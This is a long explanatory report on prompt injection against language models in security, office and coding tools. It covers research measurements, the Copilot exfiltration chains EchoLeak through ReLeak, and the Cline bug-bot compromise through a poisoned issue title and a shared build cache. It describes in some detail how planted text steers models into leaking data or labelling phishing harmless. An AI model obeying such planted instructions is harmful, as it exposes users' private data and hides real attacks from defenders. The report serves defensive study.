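# When adding a language model to a security or developer tool makes it easier to attack

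## How a language model inside a security tool can be turned against its owner

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. Since 2023, software companies have built these models into the tools that organisations use to defend their networks and write their software. The models read material that people don't have time to read, such as log files, security alerts, suspicious emails forwarded by staff, proposed changes to source code, and bug reports from strangers. They return a summary, an answer or a verdict, and some products let them act on the result. Outsiders, including attackers, write much of this material, so an attacker can influence a model's behaviour through the text it reads. A model can catch attacks that other software misses, but it can also add to the *attack surface*, which is all the points where an outsider can influence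 a system or take data from it.

Many of these products serve the *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Junior analysts do the first sorting of alerts, called *triage*, closing those they can and passing the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how analysts receive so many alerts, and so many *false positives* (harmless events that the software reports as attacks), that they burn out and struggle to spot the real intrusions.

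In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found 15 uses of language models in interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. A company with more than 150,000 employees already had a model triaging alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Another SOC had built a tool to examine over 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters. Others used models to write incident reports, turn plain questions into database queries, or make sense of logs from an unfamiliar device. A majority rejected models for core decisions such as detection. Their main fear was *over-reliance*, in which a person accepts a machine's verdict when their own check would have found the error. One security chief said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". Participants also kept raising attacks on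 the model itself, which the interviewers had left off their list of risks to discuss. These are the opinions of volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, and they do not measure how well the tools work.

Developer tools and office assistants follow the same pattern. A coding assistant reads a project's files, including the comments in them, and the descriptions of proposed changes. A bug-report bot labels, answers or closes the reports users submit. An office assistant answers questions from a company's mail and documents, including mail from unknown senders.

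### One stream of text

Suppose a vendor wants a model to sort alerts. A developer writes an instruction, the software adds the text of each alert to it, and the model receives both as one sequence of *tokens*, or word fragments. Labels mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the labels are tokens too. If an alert contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may carry it out.

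*Prompt injection* is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the product. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts it in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a log line or a bug report, and needs no account on the victim's system.

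Indirect prompt injection entered the research literature in 2023. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could steer a model from a distance by planting text where the model would retrieve it. Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and argued that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions". The delivery routes they listed already included emails to automated spam detection, and the consequences included false summaries of other people's documents and messages.

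*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why the labels protect so poorly. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the probe could learn nothing about style. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that style outweighed the labels. Passages that the model had written as its own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as a user's message.

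The same measure also tracked how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an *agent* (a language model that can take actions through tools, such as running commands, querying data or closing alerts) to leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% when it measured the most. They suspect that current defences work largely by recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why people can still break models with excellent benchmark scores by trying new attacks.

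*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented as long as a model maps instructions and data into one numerical space and nothing else enforces a separation. Ordinary computers similarly keep code and data in a shared memory and need outside enforcement to tell them apart. The proof does not address how rare successful injections can become, which is an empirical question. Developers mark untrusted text with delimiters and warnings, which are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

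### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Simon Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named prompt injection after an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes what a visitor types into a form straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or alter the database. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

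In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned security professionals not to expect the fix for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate can hide text that the model takes as an instruction about the score. Developers can train a model to rank their instructions above everything else, or mark the CV as data, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

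He prefers to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises builders to assume that the trick will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't use a language model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

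### How often injection succeeds

Successful prompt injections may become rare even if nobody can prevent them entirely. One large public measurement comes from a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, other developers, and British and American government institutes. Some of these developers' own models were targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation their text would go into and knew exactly which action to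 trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound, not as an estimate of real attack frequency.

A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% each would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but sending another email costs almost nothing.

Newer models resist injection better. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes automated attack-and-defence training, after which GPT-5.6 beat earlier OpenAI models in every resistance test. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. An evaluation published in August found that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with its "auto mode" on. Anthropic had commissioned the evaluation from an outside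 firm, Trajectory Labs, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he believed the problem was gone. No successes in 720 independent attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of around 0.4%.

Attackers also adapt, so Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, with further rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That month, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, kept prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications, although Coker (2026) describes incidents as limited in the headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

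### Leaked data, unauthorised actions and wrong verdicts

What an attacker gains from an injection depends on what the vendor has connected to the model. An attacker can steal private data if the model can reach that data, reads text that outsiders control, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. The theft, known as *data exfiltration*, fails if any one of the three is missing. Designers usually remove the model's ability to send information out, because people tend to buy the product for its access to private data and outside text.

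Stopping data from leaving doesn't prevent other harms from prompt injection. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules. Willison liked that no model takes part in deciding which requests to allow. OpenAI acknowledges in its description that an injected instruction could still reach ChatGPT and affect the accuracy of its answer.

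An *unauthorised action* depends on the agent's *tool permissions*, the list of actions and data it may use, and doesn't require a way to send data out. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In February 2026, for example, the bug-report bot of Cline, a coding assistant, made possible an unauthorised software release. The damage can also be much harder to notice. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a marketing email leads an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

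A *wrong verdict* requires the least, only some text from the attacker and a person or program that relies on the model's judgement. It undermines the main purpose of a security tool, which is to give verdicts. An intruder wants *suppression*, in which the tool labels a real attack harmless or closes the alert so that no person looks at it. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent wrong verdicts. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), false data can still mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, much as a forged invoice can mislead an honest clerk.

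### An email filter with the model on and off

A feature enlarges the attack surface if some attack works with the feature on and fails with it off, while everything else stays the same. This test helps avoid blaming a language model for attacks that would have worked without it.

An email filter might check the sender's reputation, the links and certain keywords, and perhaps run a statistical classifier trained on past spam. The vendor then adds a language model that reads each message and can release it to the inbox. An attacker sends a phishing email with a hidden line, invisible to the recipient, that tells any language model to call the message harmless. The original filter would treat that line as a few stray words and block the email because of its links. With the model on, the email may get through, and if it ever does, adding the model has enlarged the attack surface.

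SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a real attack from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice sent by email with hidden text instructing language models to classify it as benign. StrongestLayer, the security vendor that reported the attack, said it had used this technique to bypass AI scanners.

Other cases are harder to attribute to the language model. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security vendor Sublime, describe two phishing emails with hidden filler, one using text from a sportswear newsletter and the other from a romance novel. Sublime's product caught both. "We did not see it work", Wescott told IT Brew, after finding a few dozen unique cases in one week. Sublime classes the filler as indirect prompt injection, but it contains no instruction, and innocent padding can also sway a statistical classifier with no language model,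 so switching the language model off might change nothing. Sublime's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that attempts to win a benign verdict make up almost all the prompt injection the company sees in the wild. Sublime sells an AI analyst for email and profits from concern about the threat, but the pattern is plausible because it takes little to cause a wrong verdict.

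An email campaign that Microsoft (2026) tracked did not depend on a language model. It used invisible characters, which were well known in prompt injection research as a way to hide instructions from people while a model still reads them. On 9 February 2026, the number of messages in which Microsoft detected these characters rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, and it stayed high until mid-May. The emails offered business finance, and the ones Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for a model. The senders had used the characters to break up financial words so that filters would not recognise them. This works against a plain keyword filter, so switching off a language model would not make an organisation safer from it. Microsoft reports that layers of its own commercial filter unrelated to the characters flagged over 99% of the messages.

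The test counts only what a feature adds, and a model may also catch phishing that the older filter missed. *Recall* is the share of real attacks that a person, model or whole process catches. A filter with a model could have higher recall against ordinary phishing but lower recall against the few attackers who write for the model, and a buyer has to weigh the two. The model's permissions also matter. If it could only add suspicion, and never release a message that the older checks had blocked, the hidden line in the example would not help the attacker.

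### The model's reading and the code around it

Most public reports of these attacks describe several weaknesses used together, and only one of them is the model's tendency to act on text written by outsiders, which vendors can make rarer. The others are ordinary flaws in the code that controls what the model can access and where its output can go, and programmers can fix those permanently. One practitioner whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, that gave access to salary data for all employees, a familiar kind of permissions mistake.

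ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AgentForce assistant, combined planted instructions with an ordinary oversight. According to Willison, Sasi Levi of Noma Security submitted the instructions through a public sales enquiry form, and the model followed them when an employee asked about the enquiry. The researchers could get the data out because Salesforce's list of trusted web domains still included an expired one, which they registered. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on outgoing links. Willison (2025) also describes EchoLeak, in which researchers at Aim Labs used similar ordinary faults, including an incomplete link filter, to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

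Fixed rules that restrict a model can also have gaps. Anthropic had allowed Claude's chat assistant to open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer by using the permission to follow links. Anthropic removed that permission.

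Neither company's fix changed how the model handles outside text. Willison has collected dozens of such cases, and in almost all of them the vendor acted promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. So when a vendor announces that it has fixed a prompt injection flaw, it has usually blocked one such route, and the model remains vulnerable to the next outsider's text. These attacks still count against the model under the on/off test, because an expired domain on a trusted list does little harm until some program inside the company will send data to it on an outsider's instructions.

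## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a series of data leaks, 2025 to 2026

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers at two security companies published five sets of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Each could send a user's private data to an outsider, and Microsoft has since fixed all the flaws they used. Copilot is an office assistant, but like a model in a SOC, it reads text written by strangers. Microsoft had protected it with several layers of defense, so the attacks give some idea of how well such layers work against repeated attempts.

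Microsoft uses the Copilot name for more than one product. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail and documents. Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, can draw on a user's past conversations and any personal accounts the user has connected. Two of the five disclosures concern only Copilot Personal.

### EchoLeak

The earliest of the five came from Aim Labs, the research department of a company that sold protection for AI applications. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, by its head, Ravia (2025), describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot worked at the time. When an employee asked a question, Copilot searched everything the employee could open in their mailbox, OneDrive, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. It then passed the question and the most relevant passages to the model,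 OpenAI's GPT-4.

Only an organisation's own staff could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched the employee's mailbox. If the employee later asked about a subject that the email seemed to cover, Copilot could retrieve the email and give the attacker's text to the model in the same input as internal documents. When Aim Labs sent a test email, Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics.

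The employee did not have to open the email. Researchers call such an attack *zero-click*, meaning it needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product. The attacker still had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot something, and could not be sure the email would rank among the relevant passages.

Microsoft had four protections that might have stopped the attack or exposed it. One was a classifier meant to detect indirect prompt injection (which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA) in incoming text and keep it from the model. The classifier let the email through. According to Ravia, a reader could easily take the email's instructions as meant for the employee, and developers lack good collections of real injections to train such classifiers on. Business mail is also full of instructions, and the same request to gather figures may be harmless when a colleague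 acts on it but harmful when a program does.

The researchers next needed a way to get data out, because Copilot could not send email. A web address can carry data, since whoever runs the site can see the whole address requested, including anything added to the end. Microsoft therefore had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in the formatting language Copilot used. At this stage the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

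With an image, the attacker no longer needed the employee to click, because a browser fetches images as soon as it displays the page. Microsoft restricted image loading with a *content security policy*, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material. The policy blocked images from the attacker's site but allowed many of Microsoft's own domains, and some services on those domains would fetch an outside address on request. The browser could therefore contact a Microsoft server, which would then contact the attacker's. Aim Labs first found such a service in SharePoint, but the attack worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from a stranger. Aim Labs then found one in Teams that required no action from the employee.

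The researchers found that the email could get Copilot to leave out its usual source citation, which might otherwise have alerted the employee that a stranger's email had shaped the answer. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the result looked to the victim like a broken link or image.

Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full repair to May, four months after the report. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Aim Labs published its findings and Microsoft issued an advisory for the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and scored it 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity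 scale.

Aim Labs knew of no affected customer, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed there were none. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the data would have left through its own Teams service. Reddy and Gujral's title describes EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Copilot was in real use, but the only known attackers were researchers.

### Scope violation, and why each protection failed alone

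Aim Labs classed EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but thought the category too broad to guide a defence. Ravia compares the category with the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Distinguishing one type, the stack overflow, helped programmers build a specific defence, a marker value in memory that reveals the overflow. Ravia proposes a similarly narrow term for what happened in Copilot. An *LLM scope violation* occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the organisation directed the model to internal material unrelated to the email.

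Ravia's comparison with older software is another description of the confused deputy problem. The new term is useful because it describes where data goes, however the attacker words the message. A classifier judges whether a message looks like an attack, and a patient attacker can rewrite the message until it doesn't, but a rule about scope would still apply to the rewritten version.

Such a rule is hard to enforce. If an employee asks Copilot to draft a reply to a customer who wants to know when an order will ship, the customer's email should determine which internal records Copilot looks up. This differs from EchoLeak only in that the employee consented, and an employee who asks for a summary of the week's mail has not considered each message in it. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text apart from internal documents, or labelling it as material without authority. They accept that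 keeping it out would make Copilot less useful, and labels have the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured. Ravia's article ends by promoting guardrails that Aim had developed against scope violations, so the company had a commercial reason to name a new category.

The idea does help explain why four protections failed in a row. The classifier examined the email without access to the data the model would process with it. The link filter checked how an address was written but not where the data in it had come from. The content security policy restricted the employee's browser but not the requests that Microsoft's servers made afterwards. The citations depended on the model the attacker was steering. None of these protections recorded that internal data was leaving because an outsider had asked for it. Willison considered EchoLeak another example of the lethal trifecta.

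### One click on a genuine Microsoft link

Researchers at Varonis, a company that sells data-security software, found another way to attack Copilot, by putting their text in a link to Copilot itself. Microsoft allowed a web address to include a question, which Copilot ran as soon as someone opened the link. Anyone can write such a link, but Copilot treated the text as the user's own request.

Unlike the fault behind EchoLeak, this one could have been exploited even if the model separated instructions from data perfectly, because the software around it presented an outsider's words as the user's. Ordinary code can prevent this, for example by asking the user to confirm any question that arrives in a link.

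In January 2026, Varonis published Reprompt, the first of these attacks, which affected Copilot Personal. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and that the theft continued after the user had closed the chat. The attack also got past the security software that companies run on employees' computers, so employers had some reason to care about a flaw in a consumer product. According to Varonis's account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, inspecting the link would not have helped much, because after the first step the commands came from the attacker's server and the link did not reveal what they would ask for.

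In June 2026 Varonis used the same entry point to attack Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The researchers were surprised that the technique still worked, because business products are supposed to have extra safeguards. Tools that check links for phishing did not block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address.

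After the user opened the link, the attack still had to get past two safeguards. The first made dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers harmless, but only once an answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already requested the attacker's image by then. The second, the content security policy, should have blocked that request, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that fetches an image from any address a user supplies, so the request went to Bing, which passed the data on to the attacker.

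SearchLeak put at risk anything the employee could open through Copilot, including salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes. Varonis was particularly concerned about the security codes that many services send by email, since an attacker who obtains one in time may be able to take over another account. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but its CVSS score was only 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the click the attack required. A security team that prioritized by score alone would have put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, although both exposed much the same data.

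Varonis notes that the Bing relay and the badly timed safeguard are old kinds of flaw, and that the model made them exploitable here. With Copilot off, nothing inside the company would write a mailbox's contents into an image's address, so SearchLeak counts against the model under the on/off test.

The third Varonis attack, CoSnitch, became public in August 2026 and again targeted Copilot Personal. As before, a link started a request without the user's confirmation. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes how the request could collect data from the user's connected Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar and OneDrive accounts and send it out through Copilot's ability to open web addresses.

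CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory, the facts and preferences that it keeps between conversations. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared, the page could write the attacker's instructions into that memory. According to the United Nations University, the instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a move to another device. It warned that they could steer later answers, hide information or present genuine security warnings as harmless. For a tool that judges threats, dismissing real warnings is worse than a single theft of data, because it could continue long after the user had forgotten the page. The university did not report that anyone had been attacked this way.

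### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the group announced three new zero-click attacks on the business product (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak: One Year After EchoLeak*). All three began as EchoLeak had. An outsider emailed an employee, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. Microsoft's classifier did not stop any of the attacks.

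The attacks sent data out in different ways. In one, Copilot's answer contained an image, and Bing again relayed the request for it to an outside server. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) reports that Cato confirmed the leak when the receiving server logged confidential information from an internal email.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in it. One to eight minutes after the conversation ended, one of Microsoft's own services opened the link, which sent the data out of the company without anyone opening the file. According to Tamilselvan, the timing and details of the requests were consistent with an automated check of links.

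The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever they do. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers saw code inside it send confidential data directly to an outside server. Tamilselvan concludes that settings that influence how a program connects cannot replace a block enforced by the network. Microsoft raised its score for this flaw from 7.4 to 8.6, according to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report (Antipov, 2026). Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them.

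ReLeak, like the other four, was a demonstration by researchers, and no known theft has resulted from any of them. Cato says its own laboratory discovered the three attacks, and Antipov reports that on the day of publication Cato had no information about affected customers or real attacks. Some coverage made ReLeak sound like a crime in progress. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a TechRadar story, had a headline about a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

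Cato's statement is weaker evidence than Microsoft's confirmation about EchoLeak, since Cato can learn only from its own customers and tests. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the claim that no customers were affected to Microsoft in its opening summary, but only to Cato in the text below. Employees would also have seen few signs of an attack through one of these routes.

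The table lists the five disclosures. The dates when each flaw was reported and fixed come from Reddy and Gujral for EchoLeak, The Next Web for Reprompt, Varonis for SearchLeak, the United Nations University for CoSnitch and Faisal for ReLeak.

| Attack and publication | Finder | Product | Clicks needed | Data at risk | Report and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Aim Labs | Business | None | Anything in Copilot's context, including mail, files, Teams chats and chat history | Reported January 2025, repaired May 2025 |
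| Reprompt, January 2026 | Varonis | Personal | One | Name, location, details from chat history | Reported August 2025, repaired January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Varonis | Business (Enterprise Search) | One | Emails, security codes, meetings, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Repaired by 15 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Varonis | Personal | One | Connected Gmail, Drive, Calendar and OneDrive; lasting changes to memory | Reported December 2025, repaired 18 August 2026 |
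| ReLeak, December 2026 | Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs) | Business | None | Confidential data that the employee can open | Reported 29 July to 20 August 2026; repaired 17 September (sandbox), 11 November (files) and 15 November (Bing) |

### Single routes or the whole class

Ravia's 2025 article listed the domains that Copilot's content security policy allowed, including Bing. EchoLeak sent data out through Teams, and Microsoft closed that route. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but within ten weeks of its publication Cato had reported another attack that sent data out through Bing, this time without a click.

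Microsoft's fix stopped SearchLeak but left Bing usable as a way to send data out, probably because SearchLeak needed three weaknesses at once and removing any one of them was enough to stop it. If Microsoft had changed only how Copilot handled links, for example, Bing would still have fetched images that attackers got into an answer by other means. Microsoft may instead have made a more thorough repair that Cato then found a way around.

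The one-click attacks show the same pattern in how they start. Varonis used a link to start Copilot in the personal product, then in Enterprise Search, then in the personal product again. Ordinary code can prevent this fault, so its return is harder to excuse than the return of prompt injection. Microsoft appears to have fixed it one product and one variant at a time.

New features also gave attackers new ways to get data out. Microsoft has since enabled Copilot to create files and run code, and two of the three ReLeak attacks depended on those abilities. Faisal quotes Cato's assessment that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

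Cato sells AI security and benefits if customers agree with it, and there is some evidence against its view. ReLeak did not reuse EchoLeak's Teams relay, so the fix for that relay seems to have held. Researchers also publish successful attacks and rarely count failed ones. Antipov describes how Cato's specialists directed AI agents to write test scenarios, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Copilot evidently refused often enough for its refusals to be worth studying. But the same account suggests that refusals have become a weaker barrier, because a program can easily keep trying, and attackers can build such programs too.

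To stop this class of leak at the points where data exits, Microsoft would have to control every route by which an answer, a file or a program can cause a request to an outside server. The three ReLeak attacks show that these routes extend well beyond the assistant. Varonis advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exit, and to clean a model's output before the browser displays any of it. This is ordinary engineering, but Microsoft must know what each of its many services does with an address it receives. The sandbox is easier to secure, because a network block either lets traffic out or does not.

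Keeping outsiders' email away from the model whenever it can also see internal data would block the attack at the start. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in certain contexts. Such a restriction works however well the attacker writes, but it removes some of what customers bought Copilot for.

Limiting which files employees can open gives more limited protection. Copilot can access only what the employee can, so tighter permissions reduce the number of files that can leak. But as Tamilselvan notes, permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it outside the company, and Copilot checked only for permission to read.

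### Microsoft's defences and the repairs

According to these disclosures, Microsoft says it defends Copilot in layers. The classifier is supposed to catch injected instructions before the model reads them, filters remove unsafe links and formatting from the answer, the content security policy limits what the browser can load, and Copilot runs any code in isolated virtual machines. After EchoLeak, Microsoft also began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. Its advisory on EchoLeak called the fault "AI command injection", which places it in the same family as SQL injection.

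Layers of this kind make an attack harder. Aim Labs had to get past each of them to make EchoLeak zero-click, and SearchLeak would have failed if any one of its three parts had been missing. The layers work best when they are independent and each is as strong as described. The sandbox was weaker than described, at least in the environment that Cato tested. Tamilselvan observes that a browser restriction cannot govern a document scanner's traffic and that a classifier cannot enforce a sandbox's network policy. An assistant that reads confidential records, writes documents and runs code in one workflow needs a check wherever data passes from one of these steps to the next.

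Microsoft runs Copilot on its own machines, so one change protects every customer at once. This is a great advantage over software that customers install themselves, where a published flaw can stay open for months in organisations that are slow to update. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak for every business customer before the people who found them published the details, and those customers did not have to do anything.

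Customers also could not speed up repairs. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, five to fix Reprompt and eight to fix CoSnitch. It fixed ReLeak's sandbox flaw within four to seven weeks, but the other two routes stayed open for about twelve weeks or more after Cato reported them. Ravia believed that no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak in the meantime. Customers cannot easily confirm that a repair on Microsoft's servers is complete. When ReLeak became public, two of its three CVE entries were still reserved and lacked full details.

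A server-side fix can also leave earlier damage in place. On 18 August, Microsoft closed the route CoSnitch used to alter Copilot's memory, but the United Nations University advised that users could reliably remove instructions already planted there only by reviewing and resetting the memory themselves, which most people never do.

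## Cline's bug-report bot and the unauthorised software release of February 2026

The five Copilot attacks were all demonstrations by researchers. But in February 2026 an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The outsider probably got the means to do so by planting instructions in a bug report.

Most people use Cline inside a code editor, and the company had celebrated five million installations there, but it also offers a command-line version. Cline develops its software on GitHub, a website where programmers keep source code and anyone with an account can file a bug report, called an *issue*. The project runs routine jobs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job at a set time or when something happens in the project. One job built and published a test version every night. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added a job that started an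 agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, whenever somebody filed an issue. The agent was supposed to analyse the report and respond first, to save the maintainers work.

### A bot that strangers could instruct

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and traced it to a combination of settings in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). By default, Anthropic's software for running Claude on GitHub Actions responds only to people who have permission to change the project's code. Cline had switched that check off, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent. The job also copied the title of each bug report into the agent's instructions, so a stranger's text appeared alongside the maintainers'. The agent could run any command on the machine that GitHub had assigned to the job.

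Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project, using his own Claude account. In the title he planted, he asked for what looked like a routine preparatory step, which ran the attacker's code before the model could inspect it. Claude complied in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made.

The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant in the Gray Swan competition. Khan's result is consistent with that, because the low success rate of attacks on it there is an average over many people's attempts, while Khan was repeating a wording that worked. An attacker needs only one such wording and, because an open-source project's settings are public, can look for it on a copy of the project, as Khan did. A low average therefore gives little assurance that such a project's bot is safe.

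### How the bug-report job reached the release job

The agent had few permissions on GitHub itself. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes them as read-only access to the code and the ability to write on issues. The only secret the agent could reach directly was the key for Cline's paid access to Claude.

The more serious exposure came from the *build cache*, a store of downloaded components that lets later jobs start faster. GitHub lets every job on a project's main branch read and write the same cache, even if nobody set the job up to use one, so the bug-report job shared a cache with the nightly release job. An attacker who controlled the bug-report job could leave altered components in the cache, and the release job would load and run them that night. The release job held the credentials for publishing Cline, so the attacker's code could steal them.

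A job with so few permissions cannot overwrite files already in GitHub's cache, but it can cause GitHub to discard them. Until November 2025 GitHub discarded surplus files only once a day. It then began discarding them immediately, which according to Khan made the attack much easier.

Anyone who held the credentials for publishing Cline's test version could also publish the full version. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension issue credentials to a publisher, and the same publisher owned both versions. Npm, the public registry that distributes the command-line version, ties a credential to a package, and Cline published both versions as one package. Cline later told Khan that its full releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that requirement applied only to Cline's own release process, which somebody with a stolen credential could bypass.

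### Forty days without a reply

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's security address. On 8 January he wrote to a Cline developer, after another researcher had tried to get the team's attention on its Discord server. He messaged the chief executive on 18 January. On 7 February he emailed one last time and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February.

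Within 30 minutes Cline removed the bot and began replacing its credentials. It also stopped its release jobs from using the cache. On 10 February somebody wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which answered the next day that it had revoked every old credential. Cline said it had also checked every version released since 21 December and found that it had published all of them itself. The company called its slow response to the January report unacceptable.

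Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm credential, so the old, exposed one still worked. Cline says they had confirmed the change on npm's management page for organisations. That page listed no active credentials, but it did not show the exposed one.

### Version 2.3.0

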